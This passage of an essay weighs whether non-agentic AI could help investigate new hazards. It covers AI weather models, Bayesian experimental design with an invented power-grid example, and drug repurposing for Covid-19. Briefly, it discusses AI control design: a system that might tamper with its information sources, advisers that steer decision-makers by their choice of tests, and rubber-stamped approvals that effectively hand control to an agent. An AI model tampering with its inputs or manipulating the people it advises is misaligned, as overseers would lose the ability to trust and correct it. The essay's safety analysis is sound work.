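The results for single oceans are more encouraging, because the models transferred what they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. However, the record without strong tropical storms still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, and these did not help. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that condensing water releases. Transfer seems to depend on a shared mechanism, not just similar pressure. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a study of AI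 weather models and Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024, takes its title from this kind of transfer between regions.

Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather. They expect other AI weather models to fail similarly because those models learn in the same way, but they call for separate tests. Some evidence suggests that the problem is wider. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) compares the Chinese model Pangu-Weather with conventional models on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted storm paths better overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

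### Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind's hurricane model seems to be evidence that AI models can handle cases unlike their training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that for storms in 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day forecasts missed the storm's position by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 kilometres for the leading conventional system, run by the European weather centre. The AI model's three-day wind-speed forecasts were also 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, an American model built specially for hurricanes.

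The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that, through 6 September, the model had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storm paths by up to 30 per cent at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the center's, he reported.

An evaluation from outside the company is nearly as favourable. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tests FGN, a DeepMind weather model that uses the same method. For about 90 per cent of the 41 storms compared from 2025, FGN gave the storm's actual path a higher probability than the European system did. Its advantage was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole, which suggests that it can cope with more than ordinary weather. But it underestimated the strongest winds.

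Alet and colleagues write that their results challenge the conventional view that machine learning does badly on extreme events, and they are right about extremes that are in the record. Earlier AI models underestimated strong winds partly because they were trained on weather maps too coarse to show them. DeepMind's team added a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, with wind measurements, and retrained the model for each test year on data through the end of the previous year. The training data for the 2024 test therefore excluded that year's storms but included many similar ones.

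This is extremely good interpolation. It does not contradict the experiment with the hidden storms, which deliberately tested the model on cases unlike any it had seen. DeepMind's remedy was to supply more data about extremes, which nobody can do for a hazard that has never occurred.

### Orbits without gravity

Whether a model has learned any physics matters more for an unfamiliar hazard than for weather forecasting, where a forecaster can use the model without caring about this. Laws of nature still hold in conditions nobody has recorded, but a curve fitted to past data may fail there.

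Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) based their test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* on the history of astronomy. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems it had not seen, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect).

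They then trained the model a little further to give the force on each planet. If it had learned something like Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough, since the force follows directly from the masses and the distance, but its answers were poor. The researchers used another program to search for the formula that best matched those answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on the distance. A very simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times.

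Similarly, a model trained on lists of Othello moves almost always proposed legal moves but had learned little beyond what it needed to predict the next one. When researchers trained it to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the real one.

These were small models trained on one kind of data. Vafa and colleagues also tried three general language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions in five solar systems and ten of the 450 force values for each system, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and all three models are far behind those of late 2026.

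In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the way Vafa's team had built the model. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 labels and had to learn which labels represented nearby values. Liu and colleagues gave it ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited its input to the two most recent positions. With these changes, they could recover the gravitational force almost exactly from the network's internal activity.

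This shows that training a network only to predict can lead it to represent a real law. But when the network was given 100 past positions instead of two, it represented the size and shape of the ellipse, as Kepler would have done, and its forecasts were more accurate. Anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would have rejected the one that represented the law. The researchers also knew in advance that Newton's equations need only two positions, and what force to look for inside the network, but nobody has such knowledge about an unfamiliar hazard.

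### What 6,749 scientists thought of AI research ideas

Language models have an advantage over models of storms and orbits because they are trained on scientists' explanations as well as data. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models come up with new explanations. They extracted the puzzle and background from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, removed the papers' own hypotheses, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses. They then had 6,749 scientists rate ideas based on the scientists' own papers for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they would be to adopt them.

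The average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field, and lowest in social science. It is hard to say how bad that is, because the scientists did not rate colleagues' ideas on the same scale. They also thought an AI idea more probable, and were more willing to adopt it, the more it resembled their own proposals.

A null hypothesis states that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Humans do not often propose null hypotheses, and every model in the study proposed them less often than the human authors did. Even research systems that searched the web rarely proposed them. Bao and colleagues suspect that the models have few examples to learn from, because scientists seldom publish negative results.

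Anyone investigating a new hazard spends much of their time ruling things out. Molina and Rowland's argument depended on the claim that no process in the lower atmosphere destroys chlorofluorocarbons quickly enough to keep them out of the stratosphere. A model that seldom proposes such negative claims unprompted would be a poor investigator by itself. But the study measured what models propose unprompted, and a scientist can ask for reasons to think that a suspected cause is harmless. Models that reason at length before answering also produced more varied ideas than ordinary chatbots, which tended to repeat one another.

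AI systems also had difficulty sorting the good ideas from the bad. When Bao and colleagues had them rate the same ideas, the correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35. A general model could easily list a thousand ways a new chemical might do harm, but someone would then have to decide which are worth testing in a laboratory.

The survey also tests only fairly small steps. Each model received a well-described puzzle from an active field and had to suggest what its authors might try. The survey does not measure how models would do on a danger with no research literature, or how the considerably stronger models of late 2026 would do on either kind of problem.

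### The mathematics manuscripts

In mathematics, AI has done much more than make plausible suggestions. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent.

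Nobody had published solutions to these problems, so the model could not have copied them. A new proof usually combines known methods in a new way, sometimes including one from a distant branch of the subject. The model's solutions are much stronger evidence of transfer than anything in the weather or orbit studies, and they come from a general model.

It is less clear what this work shows about systems that only answer questions. Mowshowitz writes that most problems took a single prompt, which shows how little people steered the work. But a model can work for hours after one prompt, running programs as it goes, so we can't tell from the number of prompts how long or how independently it worked. The Xena Project says in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45 per cent of papers came with computer-checkable proof code. Writing such code normally takes repeated attempts,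 using the checking program along the way.

It is therefore safest to treat the manuscripts as evidence about AI that is non-agentic in the loose sense, which allows a system to run code on a closed computer until its task is done. They do not show that a system restricted to giving answers could do the same. However, proving a theorem requires no influence on the outside world, so in principle all this work could be done on an offline machine.

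Mathematics also differs from hazard research in ways that favour the model. Somebody had already stated each problem precisely, and a proof is either valid or not. The model made no progress on 91 per cent of the problems, but those failures did no harm beyond the cost of the computing. In hazard research, a false alarm about a widely used chemical could cost an industry billions, and a false reassurance could cost far more. Checking either might take years of measurements.

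### Zahavy's argument that language models cannot jump

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind accepts that AI is becoming very good at proofs but argues that something essential is still missing. Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Suppose a certain poison destroys the kidneys (the rule), an animal swallowed the poison (the case), and its kidneys failed (the result). Deduction infers the result from the rule and the case. Induction infers the rule from many cases and results. Abduction starts with a surprising result and guesses at a case, or a new rule, that would explain it.

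Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that scientific invention requires. His example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, experiments had confirmed one of the central assumptions of Newton's theory of gravity to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to learn from. Einstein instead imagined a person in free fall, who would feel no weight, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing.

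Zahavy grants that a modern language model could plausibly derive Einstein's theory from his assumptions, and might even identify the conflict between Newton's physics and the theory of electromagnetism. But he thinks it could not come up with the assumptions, because it has learned physics only from text and has no experience of falling.

OpenAI's manuscripts partly fit this argument, since a proof is a deduction. But to find a proof for an open problem, someone has to guess at a construction or an intermediate claim that nobody has stated, then check that it works. Zahavy himself says that mathematics needs the abductive jump, in a form suited to abstract objects. If he is right, the manuscripts are evidence that a language model can make some of these jumps, but not that it can invent the premises of a new physical theory.

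One of Zahavy's own examples now also counts against his argument. He describes the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require the solver to infer a hidden rule from two to five examples, as a test of part of the abductive process. On the second version, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Zahavy can reply that the puzzles leave out the other part, imagining the experiment that raises the question. He may be right, but that gap is smaller than the one he described in January. The claim that only bodily experience can fill it rests largely on one physicist's account of how his mind worked.

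Even if Zahavy is right about Einstein, this limitation may affect only a small share of unforeseen hazards. Peirce's definition covers both guessing at a case and inventing a rule. Doctors guess at cases every day, and so do language models when someone describes symptoms to them. Inventing a rule on the scale of general relativity is very rare. A danger that arose from unknown physics might require it, but the ozone problem did not.

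His proposed remedy is AI that can intervene in a simulated world, for instance by cutting the cable of an imaginary lift to see what happens. Such a system would choose actions, even if the actions are simulated, so it would be "non-agentic" only in the loose sense.

### The case for narrow tools

Most successes in weather forecasting have come from narrow tools. DeepMind's hurricane model predicts hurricanes better than any general system, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as reading a chemistry paper. Domain-specific systems may be enough for most research, according to the Scientist AI paper. If that is right, a society could get much of the benefit of AI in science without building a system broad enough to outwit it, which would be considerably safer.

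Bao and colleagues trained models on scientists' ratings of ideas to predict which of two ideas a scientist would prefer. Models specialised in a single field did slightly better than one general model when the field had plenty of data.

Narrow tools can also handle cases outside the historical record if they are built on the right laws. Conventional weather models calculate the motion of air and heat from physical equations, which hold even for a storm of record strength. Sun and colleagues suggest combining these models with AI. A fast AI model would pick out simulations that seem to be heading towards an extreme, a physics-based model would calculate them properly, and the AI model would then train on the results. Qiang Sun, the study's first author, still recommended this combination in an April 2026 press release carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026).

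Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a weather model rather than a general AI to look for disasters that have not happened. The model let them calculate how small changes in a storm's starting conditions alter the outcome. They started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and searched for changes that would make it turn west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012 before it struck the East Coast of the United States. The storm they found followed a path like Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They found similar possibilities for four other hurricanes. Emergency planners can prepare for such storms before they occur.

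All of these tools work because somebody already knew the danger was a storm. For known kinds of hazard, physical defences and a good set of narrow tools may provide most of the protection, and the burden of proof should be on those who want something broader.

### When nobody knows which field a hazard belongs to

In the 1990s, vultures began to die in enormous numbers across South Asia. Many researchers suspected an infectious disease. In 2004, the veterinary scientist Lindsay Oaks and colleagues showed that the cause in Pakistan was diclofenac, a common painkiller that farmers gave to their cattle. Vultures that fed on the carcasses of treated cattle died of kidney failure. A tool for identifying viruses could not have found the cause, however much anyone improved it, because finding it required knowledge of veterinary drugs.

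A narrow tool gives the best answer available within its field, often without any sign that the question belongs to another field. Similarly, weather models trained without strong storms gave ordinary-looking forecasts for Hurricane Lee. A general model can list candidate causes from virology, toxicology, nutrition and farming practice, and suggest an observation that would tell them apart. Once investigators know which field the problem belongs to, they can use the narrow tools.

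The advantage grows when a hazard spans more than one field. A hundred specialities form 4,950 pairs, too many for anyone to build and maintain a separate tool for each. A language model trained on the literature of all hundred at least has the material in one place. There is some evidence that such models can combine scattered facts. Vafa and colleagues cite experiments in which language models inferred something from separate pieces of their training data and then used it in new tasks. The mathematics manuscripts also suggest this, though for problems people had already stated.

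By the mid-1930s, physicists had a theory of how sunlight creates the ozone layer, and chemists had studied in the laboratory how chlorine breaks ozone down. If a user had thought to ask where the new refrigerant gases would end up, a general model with access to both literatures might have raised the possibility of harm forty years early. The model could not have established that the gases were accumulating in the air, because that took measurements, which the British scientist James Lovelock made over the Atlantic in the early 1970s.

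## How a non-agentic system could help investigate a new hazard

Most investigations need many measurements like Lovelock's, each depending on the last, which makes them a difficult case for the claim that AI can be general-purpose without being agentic. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that the claim still holds, and propose that the system do the reasoning at each step while people do the experiments.

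### The research cycle

Their cycle has five steps.

1. People give the system the data they have.
2. The system proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability.
3. It proposes experiments, favouring those most likely to reduce the uncertainty about which theory is true.
4. People carry out an experiment or simulate it.
5. The result joins the data, the system recalculates the probabilities, and the cycle starts again.

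The system updates the probability of each theory using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the theory's earlier probability by the probability of the new data under that theory, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Shorter theories start out more probable, because each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable.

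The cycle is older than today's language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam represented competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Adam did all five steps itself, within one small field. Bengio and colleagues propose a roughly similar system that would know far more but would not run experiments itself.

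### Expected information gain

The third step needs a measure of how informative an experiment is likely to be. The usual one is expected information gain, which Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, trace to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. It is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the theories have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

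*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

Entropy is zero when one theory is certain and one bit when two theories are equally likely. It grows as more theories stay in contention. The expected information gain of an experiment is

*IG* = *H*(now) − expected *H*(after the result).

An experiment's expected information gain is how uncertain the investigators are now, minus how uncertain they expect to be once they have the result. The second term is an average over the possible results, weighted by how probable each one is. A single result can leave the investigators more uncertain than before, for instance by discrediting their favourite theory, but the average is never higher than their current uncertainty. The expected gain is zero if every theory predicts the same outcome.

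### An invented example: failures in a power grid

Suppose that parts of a national power grid keep failing and nobody knows why. The system considers three possible causes, giving a probability of 0.5 to a solar storm, 0.3 to a firmware fault in substation equipment, and 0.2 to an intrusion by hackers. The entropy of this distribution is 1.49 bits.

The operators can run two tests. In one, crews visit transformers and look for signs of the stray currents that solar storms cause. In the other, an engineer checks whether the failed devices all had the same firmware version. A shared version would be likely if a firmware fault caused the failures, and fairly likely if an intrusion did, since hackers often exploit a weakness in one version.

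| Cause | Probability now | Chance that A is positive | Chance that B is positive | Probability after a positive B | Probability after a negative B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar storm | 50% | 90% | 10% | 13% | 74% |
| Firmware fault | 30% | 10% | 80% | 62% | 10% |
| Intrusion | 20% | 10% | 50% | 26% | 16% |

Test A has a 50 per cent chance of being positive, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. A positive result would raise the probability of a solar storm to 90 per cent and cut the entropy to 0.57 bits. A negative result would lower that probability to 10 per cent but leave 1.34 bits of entropy, because the operators still could not tell a firmware fault from an intrusion. The average entropy after test A is 0.95 bits, a reduction of about 0.53 bits. The same calculation gives a reduction of about 0.31 bits for test B.

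Test A is therefore more informative, but it takes six hours, while test B takes one. A yields about 0.09 bits per hour and B yields 0.31, so operators who need information quickly would start with B.

Suppose they do, and the result is positive. The system multiplies each cause's probability by the chance of a positive result, which gives 0.05 for the storm, 0.24 for the firmware fault and 0.10 for the intrusion. It then divides each number by their sum, 0.39, to get the probabilities in the table. The firmware fault is now much more likely than either of the others, at 62 per cent.

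The expected gain from the remaining test, Test A, has fallen from 0.53 bits to 0.26, because it mainly shows whether there was a storm and the operators now doubt there was one. The system has to rank the tests again after every result, which takes a lot of arithmetic but doesn't require the system to have a goal of its own.

### Information, speed or lives

*Active Inference with People* (2026) quotes Lindley's view that information gain suits experiments whose goal "is not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". But people facing a new hazard have to make decisions, and the most informative test may not help them do so.

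Suppose the grid operators can respond in only one way at first. They can protect the transformers against a storm, restore the old firmware, or cut the control network off from the outside. After a wrong choice, ten people will die if the cause is a storm or a firmware fault, and a hundred if it is an intrusion, because the hackers will go on to attack hospitals.

Without any test, the best choice is to cut off the network. The probability that this is the wrong response is 0.8, and ten people would die if it were, so the expected number of deaths is 8. Protecting the transformers would lead to 23 expected deaths and restoring the firmware to 25.

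Test B gains the most information per hour, but on its own it wouldn't reduce expected deaths, because cutting off the network is still the best choice whether the result is positive or negative. Test A would reduce expected deaths from 8 to 5.5, because a positive result would make it better to protect the transformers.

Statisticians call this difference of 2.5 lives the expected value of sample information. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) gives the corresponding rule, which is to stop collecting data and decide once the loss from gathering the next batch exceeds its value. If waiting six hours would lead to more than 2.5 deaths, the operators should skip both tests and cut off the network immediately.

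So test A gives the most information, and test B gives the most per hour. To save the most lives, the operators should either run test A or run no test, depending on how much harm a delay would do. A non-agentic system could estimate every number in these calculations, but someone would still have to decide, preferably before the emergency, which quantity should count and how to weigh lives against a day without electronic payments for the whole country.

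The people who design the tests will often not be the ones who decide. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026), experimenters judge a test by the loss they expect when someone else uses a different rule to act on the data. By this measure, neither test is worth running if a minister has already decided to treat the failures as an attack. This approach is useful for human planners but risky to build into an AI adviser, because an adviser that picks tests for their likely effect on the minister is steering the minister. Yudkowsky had the same worry about explanations.

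### Where the candidate experiments come from

The grid operators had only two tests to compare. Most real investigations have too many possible experiments to list, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to propose them.

The training uses simulated results. The system picks a candidate experiment, picks a theory at random according to the current probabilities, and draws an outcome from that theory's predictions. It then divides the outcome's probability under that theory by its overall probability and takes the logarithm. For example, if the theory is a solar storm and test A comes out positive, the result is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. The average of many such numbers is the expected information gain. One network learns to estimate this average from a description of the experiment, and a second learns to propose experiments with higher expected information gain more often.

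The second network is mildly goal-directed because it favors more informative experiments. Bengio and colleagues warn that such a system, when designing real experiments, might find ways to tamper with its sources of information. They suggest defining the experiments to rule out such tampering.

An experiment can be dangerous even if the system proposes it honestly. For example, installing the suspect firmware in a working substation to see what happens could be very informative but also harmful. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the non-agentic system estimate each experiment's chance of causing harm and block any experiment for which that chance exceeds a limit. The people asked to run an experiment could also reject it.

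Ordinary language models can already do some of this work. Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Informative Actions*, gave DeepSeek and Qwen models 30 invented research problems. In each, a neural network had improved, and the language model had to plan an experiment to find out which of six components was responsible. It could remove components and repeat trials within a budget. With only 693 possible designs, the researchers could calculate the information gain of every one.

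When the models specified the whole experiment, their designs yielded 53 to 77 per cent as much information per unit of cost as the best affordable design. When they named only a type of action and a fixed rule filled in the details, the figure was 13 per cent. That rule always chose small experiments, and a competent engineer might have chosen the details better. Still, anyone using AI advice in an emergency should ask for the complete design, including how many measurements to take.

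### A system that seeks no experiments

Fornasiere and colleagues write that Scientist AI performs no experiments and does not seek understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions rather than looking for a way to tell them apart.

LawZero's division of the system into parts explains how a non-agentic design could still include a network that proposes informative experiments. The central part, the Predictor, reports probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds an Explainer, which suggests intermediate statements that bear on the question, and a Scaffold of ordinary code, which decides what to ask and what to release. Any agency the system needs goes into that code, where people can inspect it.

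In the grid example, the code would query the Predictor for the probability that test A is positive if there was a storm, and do the same for the other causes and the other test. It would then calculate the gains. The preference for information is written in a few lines of code that the operators can read and change.

One drawback is that if nobody asks about tests, the Predictor will leave the probabilities of the three causes at 50, 30 and 20 per cent indefinitely. A curious scientist might investigate something odd for years without being asked, as Lovelock did. A society relying on a Predictor needs people or programs to supply the questions. The advantage is that the Predictor has no goal that would lead it to cause a blackout in order to learn from it.

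The difference between a research cycle and an agent is also smaller than it looks. A research cycle feeds new observations back to the system, just as scaffolding does. It isn't an agent because people choose the next step and may choose differently from what the system proposed. If tired staff approve every proposal without reading it, they are in effect carrying out an agent's decisions.

### When the true cause is not on the list

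Bayes' rule can only divide probability among theories that somebody has put forward. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) includes a proof that, under certain conditions, the probabilities settle on the true theory as data accumulate, provided that the theory's initial probability was above zero. A theory that starts at zero stays there, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it.

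The Iberian blackout shows how easily a list of possible causes can leave out the true one. On 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Early explanations included a cyberattack and a solar flare, according to Science Feedback's *What caused Iberia's blackout* (2025). Carbon Brief's *What we do – and do not – know about the blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) describes others, including a "rare atmospheric phenomenon" and too much solar power.

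Almost eleven months later, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel. The blackout was the first of its kind in Europe. Voltage rose too high and generators disconnected to avoid damage, which pushed the voltage higher still. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) adds that operators had just calmed some oscillations in the grid with measures that also raised the voltage. The automatic defence plans in both countries switched on but could not stop this type of failure.

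Two of the three causes in the invented example were among the early suspects in Iberia. Suppose three failures in the example are really due to excess voltage, which neither test measures, and both tests are negative each time. The system multiplies and rescales as before, and the probability of an intrusion rises from 20 per cent to 90, because an intrusion fits the results less badly than the other two causes do. The operators would get little warning of the error, since an intrusion would produce these results about 9 per cent of the time, which is unlikely but not extraordinary.

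Statisticians call this situation misspecification. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) explains that no theory under consideration matches the real process, but some still capture parts of it better than others. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists what can go wrong: the probabilities may swing back and forth forever, they may not match real frequencies, and conclusions about hidden causes may be mistaken. The choice of tests suffers too. Abdulsamad and colleagues point out that expected information gain relies on the assumed theories twice, once to predict the results and once to interpret them. It can therefore favour tests that look highly informative but are not, such as tests A and B, which are good at separating three wrong answers.

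One remedy is to give the evidence less weight. Abdulsamad and colleagues derive a cautious version of Bayes' rule that raises the probability of the data under each theory to a power between zero and one. With a power of one half, the probability of an intrusion reaches 62 per cent instead of 90. This would make the operators less confident in the wrong answer, but it would not help them find the right one.

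Adding "something else" to the list is another possible remedy, but it helps little because a theory that makes no particular prediction can't gain much probability from the evidence. Suppose "something else" starts with a probability of 5 per cent and implies an even chance that each test will be positive. After the same six negative results, its probability falls to about 4 per cent.

Naming the cause works much better. If excess voltage is on the list with a probability of only 1 per cent, and predicts each negative result with 95 per cent confidence, its probability rises to 27 per cent after three negative results. Two more would make it more probable than the intrusion.

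This is a strong argument for breadth. Voltage control is a standard topic in power engineering, so a general model asked for possible causes would very probably have included it. King describes an older example from medicine. In 1986 Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, through research on blood thickness. No publication had connected the two, although the findings he combined had already been published.

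In principle, Scientist AI should give some probability to any theory that can be written down, because Bengio and colleagues put no limit on the length of theories. In practice, the Explainer can suggest only a few statements for each question, and the true cause may not be among them. The 2026 paper acknowledges that its theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

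The system's preference for short theories may also hinder an investigation. ENTSO-E's panel found that the Iberian blackout resulted from a combination of faults in voltage control, generator settings and manual procedures. A theory that combines several faults takes longer to write down than "it was hackers", so the system initially gives it a much lower probability and needs more evidence to favour it. People can help by adding theories of their own, and by asking the system how likely the data would be if several things had gone wrong together.

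### Who does what at each stage

Diagnosis is only one stage of protecting people from a hazard. The table shows who or what does the work at each stage under the strict version of the middle path, in which the system only answers questions.

| Stage | System | People |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Estimates how unusual a reading is | Install sensors, submit the readings, set the alarm level |
| Diagnosis | Suggests causes, updates their probabilities, ranks tests | Add missing causes, choose and run the tests |
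| Designing a remedy | Proposes remedies and predicts side effects | Decide which side effects are acceptable |
| Testing | Designs trials and analyses the results | Give consent, run the trials, stop them if necessary |
| Production | Suggests manufacturing methods and likely bottlenecks | Provide the money, materials and factories |
| Deployment | Forecasts the effects of rival plans | Make the decision, carry it out and answer for it |

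Scientist AI cannot watch for a new hazard on its own, because it is meant to remember nothing from one query to the next. A simple program has to send it the latest readings together with the earlier ones, perhaps every hour, with a query about whether anything looks wrong. The program will send only what its developers thought worth measuring, and in 1960 they would not have included the concentration of refrigerants over the Atlantic.

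Diagnosis is harder when the suspect is a person. King observes that science suits AI partly because nature does not try to deceive anyone, whereas opponents in cybersecurity do. A hacker who wanted the firmware to look responsible could attack only devices that run the same version, and test B would then be positive. The system has to allow for this in its 50 per cent figure for that result. Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest that the public version of Scientist AI should refuse questions about how agents behave, so grid operators would need special access to ask what an intruder would do next.

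The system's safeguards could also hinder a remedy. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent, then estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the system returns no prediction. Investigators of a mass poisoning might need to ask almost the same question about a factory. LawZero's rule compares the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent, so it should in principle help them, because silence would also lead to deaths. But the system would have to distinguish real investigators from impostors, and a claim typed into a query is poor evidence of who the user is.

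Good forecasts can prevent mistakes in production and deployment, but a vaccine factory takes just as long to build when an AI plans it as when a person does. In the table, "people" can also mean simple machines under their control. Bengio and colleagues accept narrow agents, such as a robot that runs drug tests, if their actions are limited to one job. Some responses have to be automatic. In Iberia, staff switched on voltage-reducing equipment by hand and ran out of time.

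### Closing the loop in biomedical research

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) gives a more conventional account of AI in research. It reports that laboratories have confirmed several findings produced by AI systems, but that the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal".

Checking a result in mathematics often takes almost no effort, but in biology each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. An AI system would have to reason over days or months and learn from feedback that is sparse, late and noisy.

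Other recent work supports this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found only nine systems that close the loop. For seven of them, a computer could check the results mechanically. Only one, a 2020 materials-research system called CAMEO, had outside confirmation from physical experiments. Adam ran physical experiments years earlier, so the count depends on which systems a survey includes and its standard of proof. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) calls laboratory validation the main bottleneck in biological discovery.

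If laboratory work is the slowest step, having people order the tests adds little delay. Test A takes six hours whether an agent or an engineer orders it, and an agent that saved ten minutes of human deliberation would shorten the job by under 3 per cent. An agent saves more time when tests are quick and numerous. In the aptamer project, which searched for short strands of DNA that bind to chosen targets, AI agents guided several rounds of experiments. When the molecules began binding to the wrong targets, the agents worked out why from the raw sequencing data and switched to other families of molecules. With robots doing the laboratory work, waiting for a person to approve every such change could become the slowest step.

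Zitnik and colleagues leave the choice of experiments to scientists. The AI reviews hypotheses as results come in and keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis that prompted it. Such a record would be valuable in an emergency, when dozens of teams are testing different ideas and nobody has time to read everything.

This division of labour is close to that of Bengio and colleagues, but it uses a different kind of AI. Zitnik and colleagues want agentic methods that learn over time from the results of experiments. LawZero forbids any training that rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. It would add new results to the data for a later training run, and until then users could include those results in their questions. Zitnik and colleagues' approach is therefore non-agentic at most in the loose sense, as are the research systems that have produced confirmed findings. LawZero's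 approach has much less of a track record. As of July 2026, its researchers had specified what the first stage of the system, which sorts facts from claims in the training data, must achieve, but had not published a complete algorithm for it.

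## What human-directed AI has contributed in disease emergencies

Epidemics are the best-documented cases of people using AI against a new danger, because health agencies and researchers record when each stage of the response began. They are only a partial test of general-purpose AI without agency, because a new virus is usually a new instance of a familiar kind of hazard, and most of the AI systems people have used against epidemics covered only biology or medicine. But they show how much an AI system's advice helps when people still have to run the trials, make the vaccines and reach the patients.

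### How a database search led to baricitinib

In January 2020, scientists at BenevolentAI, a London company that uses AI in drug discovery, looked for an existing drug to treat Covid-19 because there was no time to develop a new one. Their main tool was a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the protein it blocks. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) is the company's own account of the search.

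The graph contained little about the new virus, so the team ran text-reading software over recent papers on coronaviruses. This added about 40,000 links to the graph. They then searched it for the human proteins most associated with the infection and found 556. Another program drew these proteins as a network and grouped the ones that interact.

One small group of proteins was involved in endocytosis, the process by which a cell takes in material from outside. The scientists guessed that the virus used this process to enter cells. They searched the literature for more endocytosis proteins and added others involved in inflammation, since severe cases involved an overactive immune response. After three rounds of changes, the network had 657 proteins.

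Finally, the team asked for approved drugs that act on both endocytosis and inflammation, and the graph returned 16. Nine were too weak against the endocytosis proteins at normal doses. Sunitinib, a cancer drug, was strong enough against those proteins, but safe doses would leave too little in the blood to calm the immune system. Fedratinib lost much of its strength in living cells. Baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, was strong enough against both endocytosis and inflammation at safe doses. *Knowledge Graphs for COVID-19*, a review of such databases, adds that patients take it only once a day and that its side effects are acceptable.

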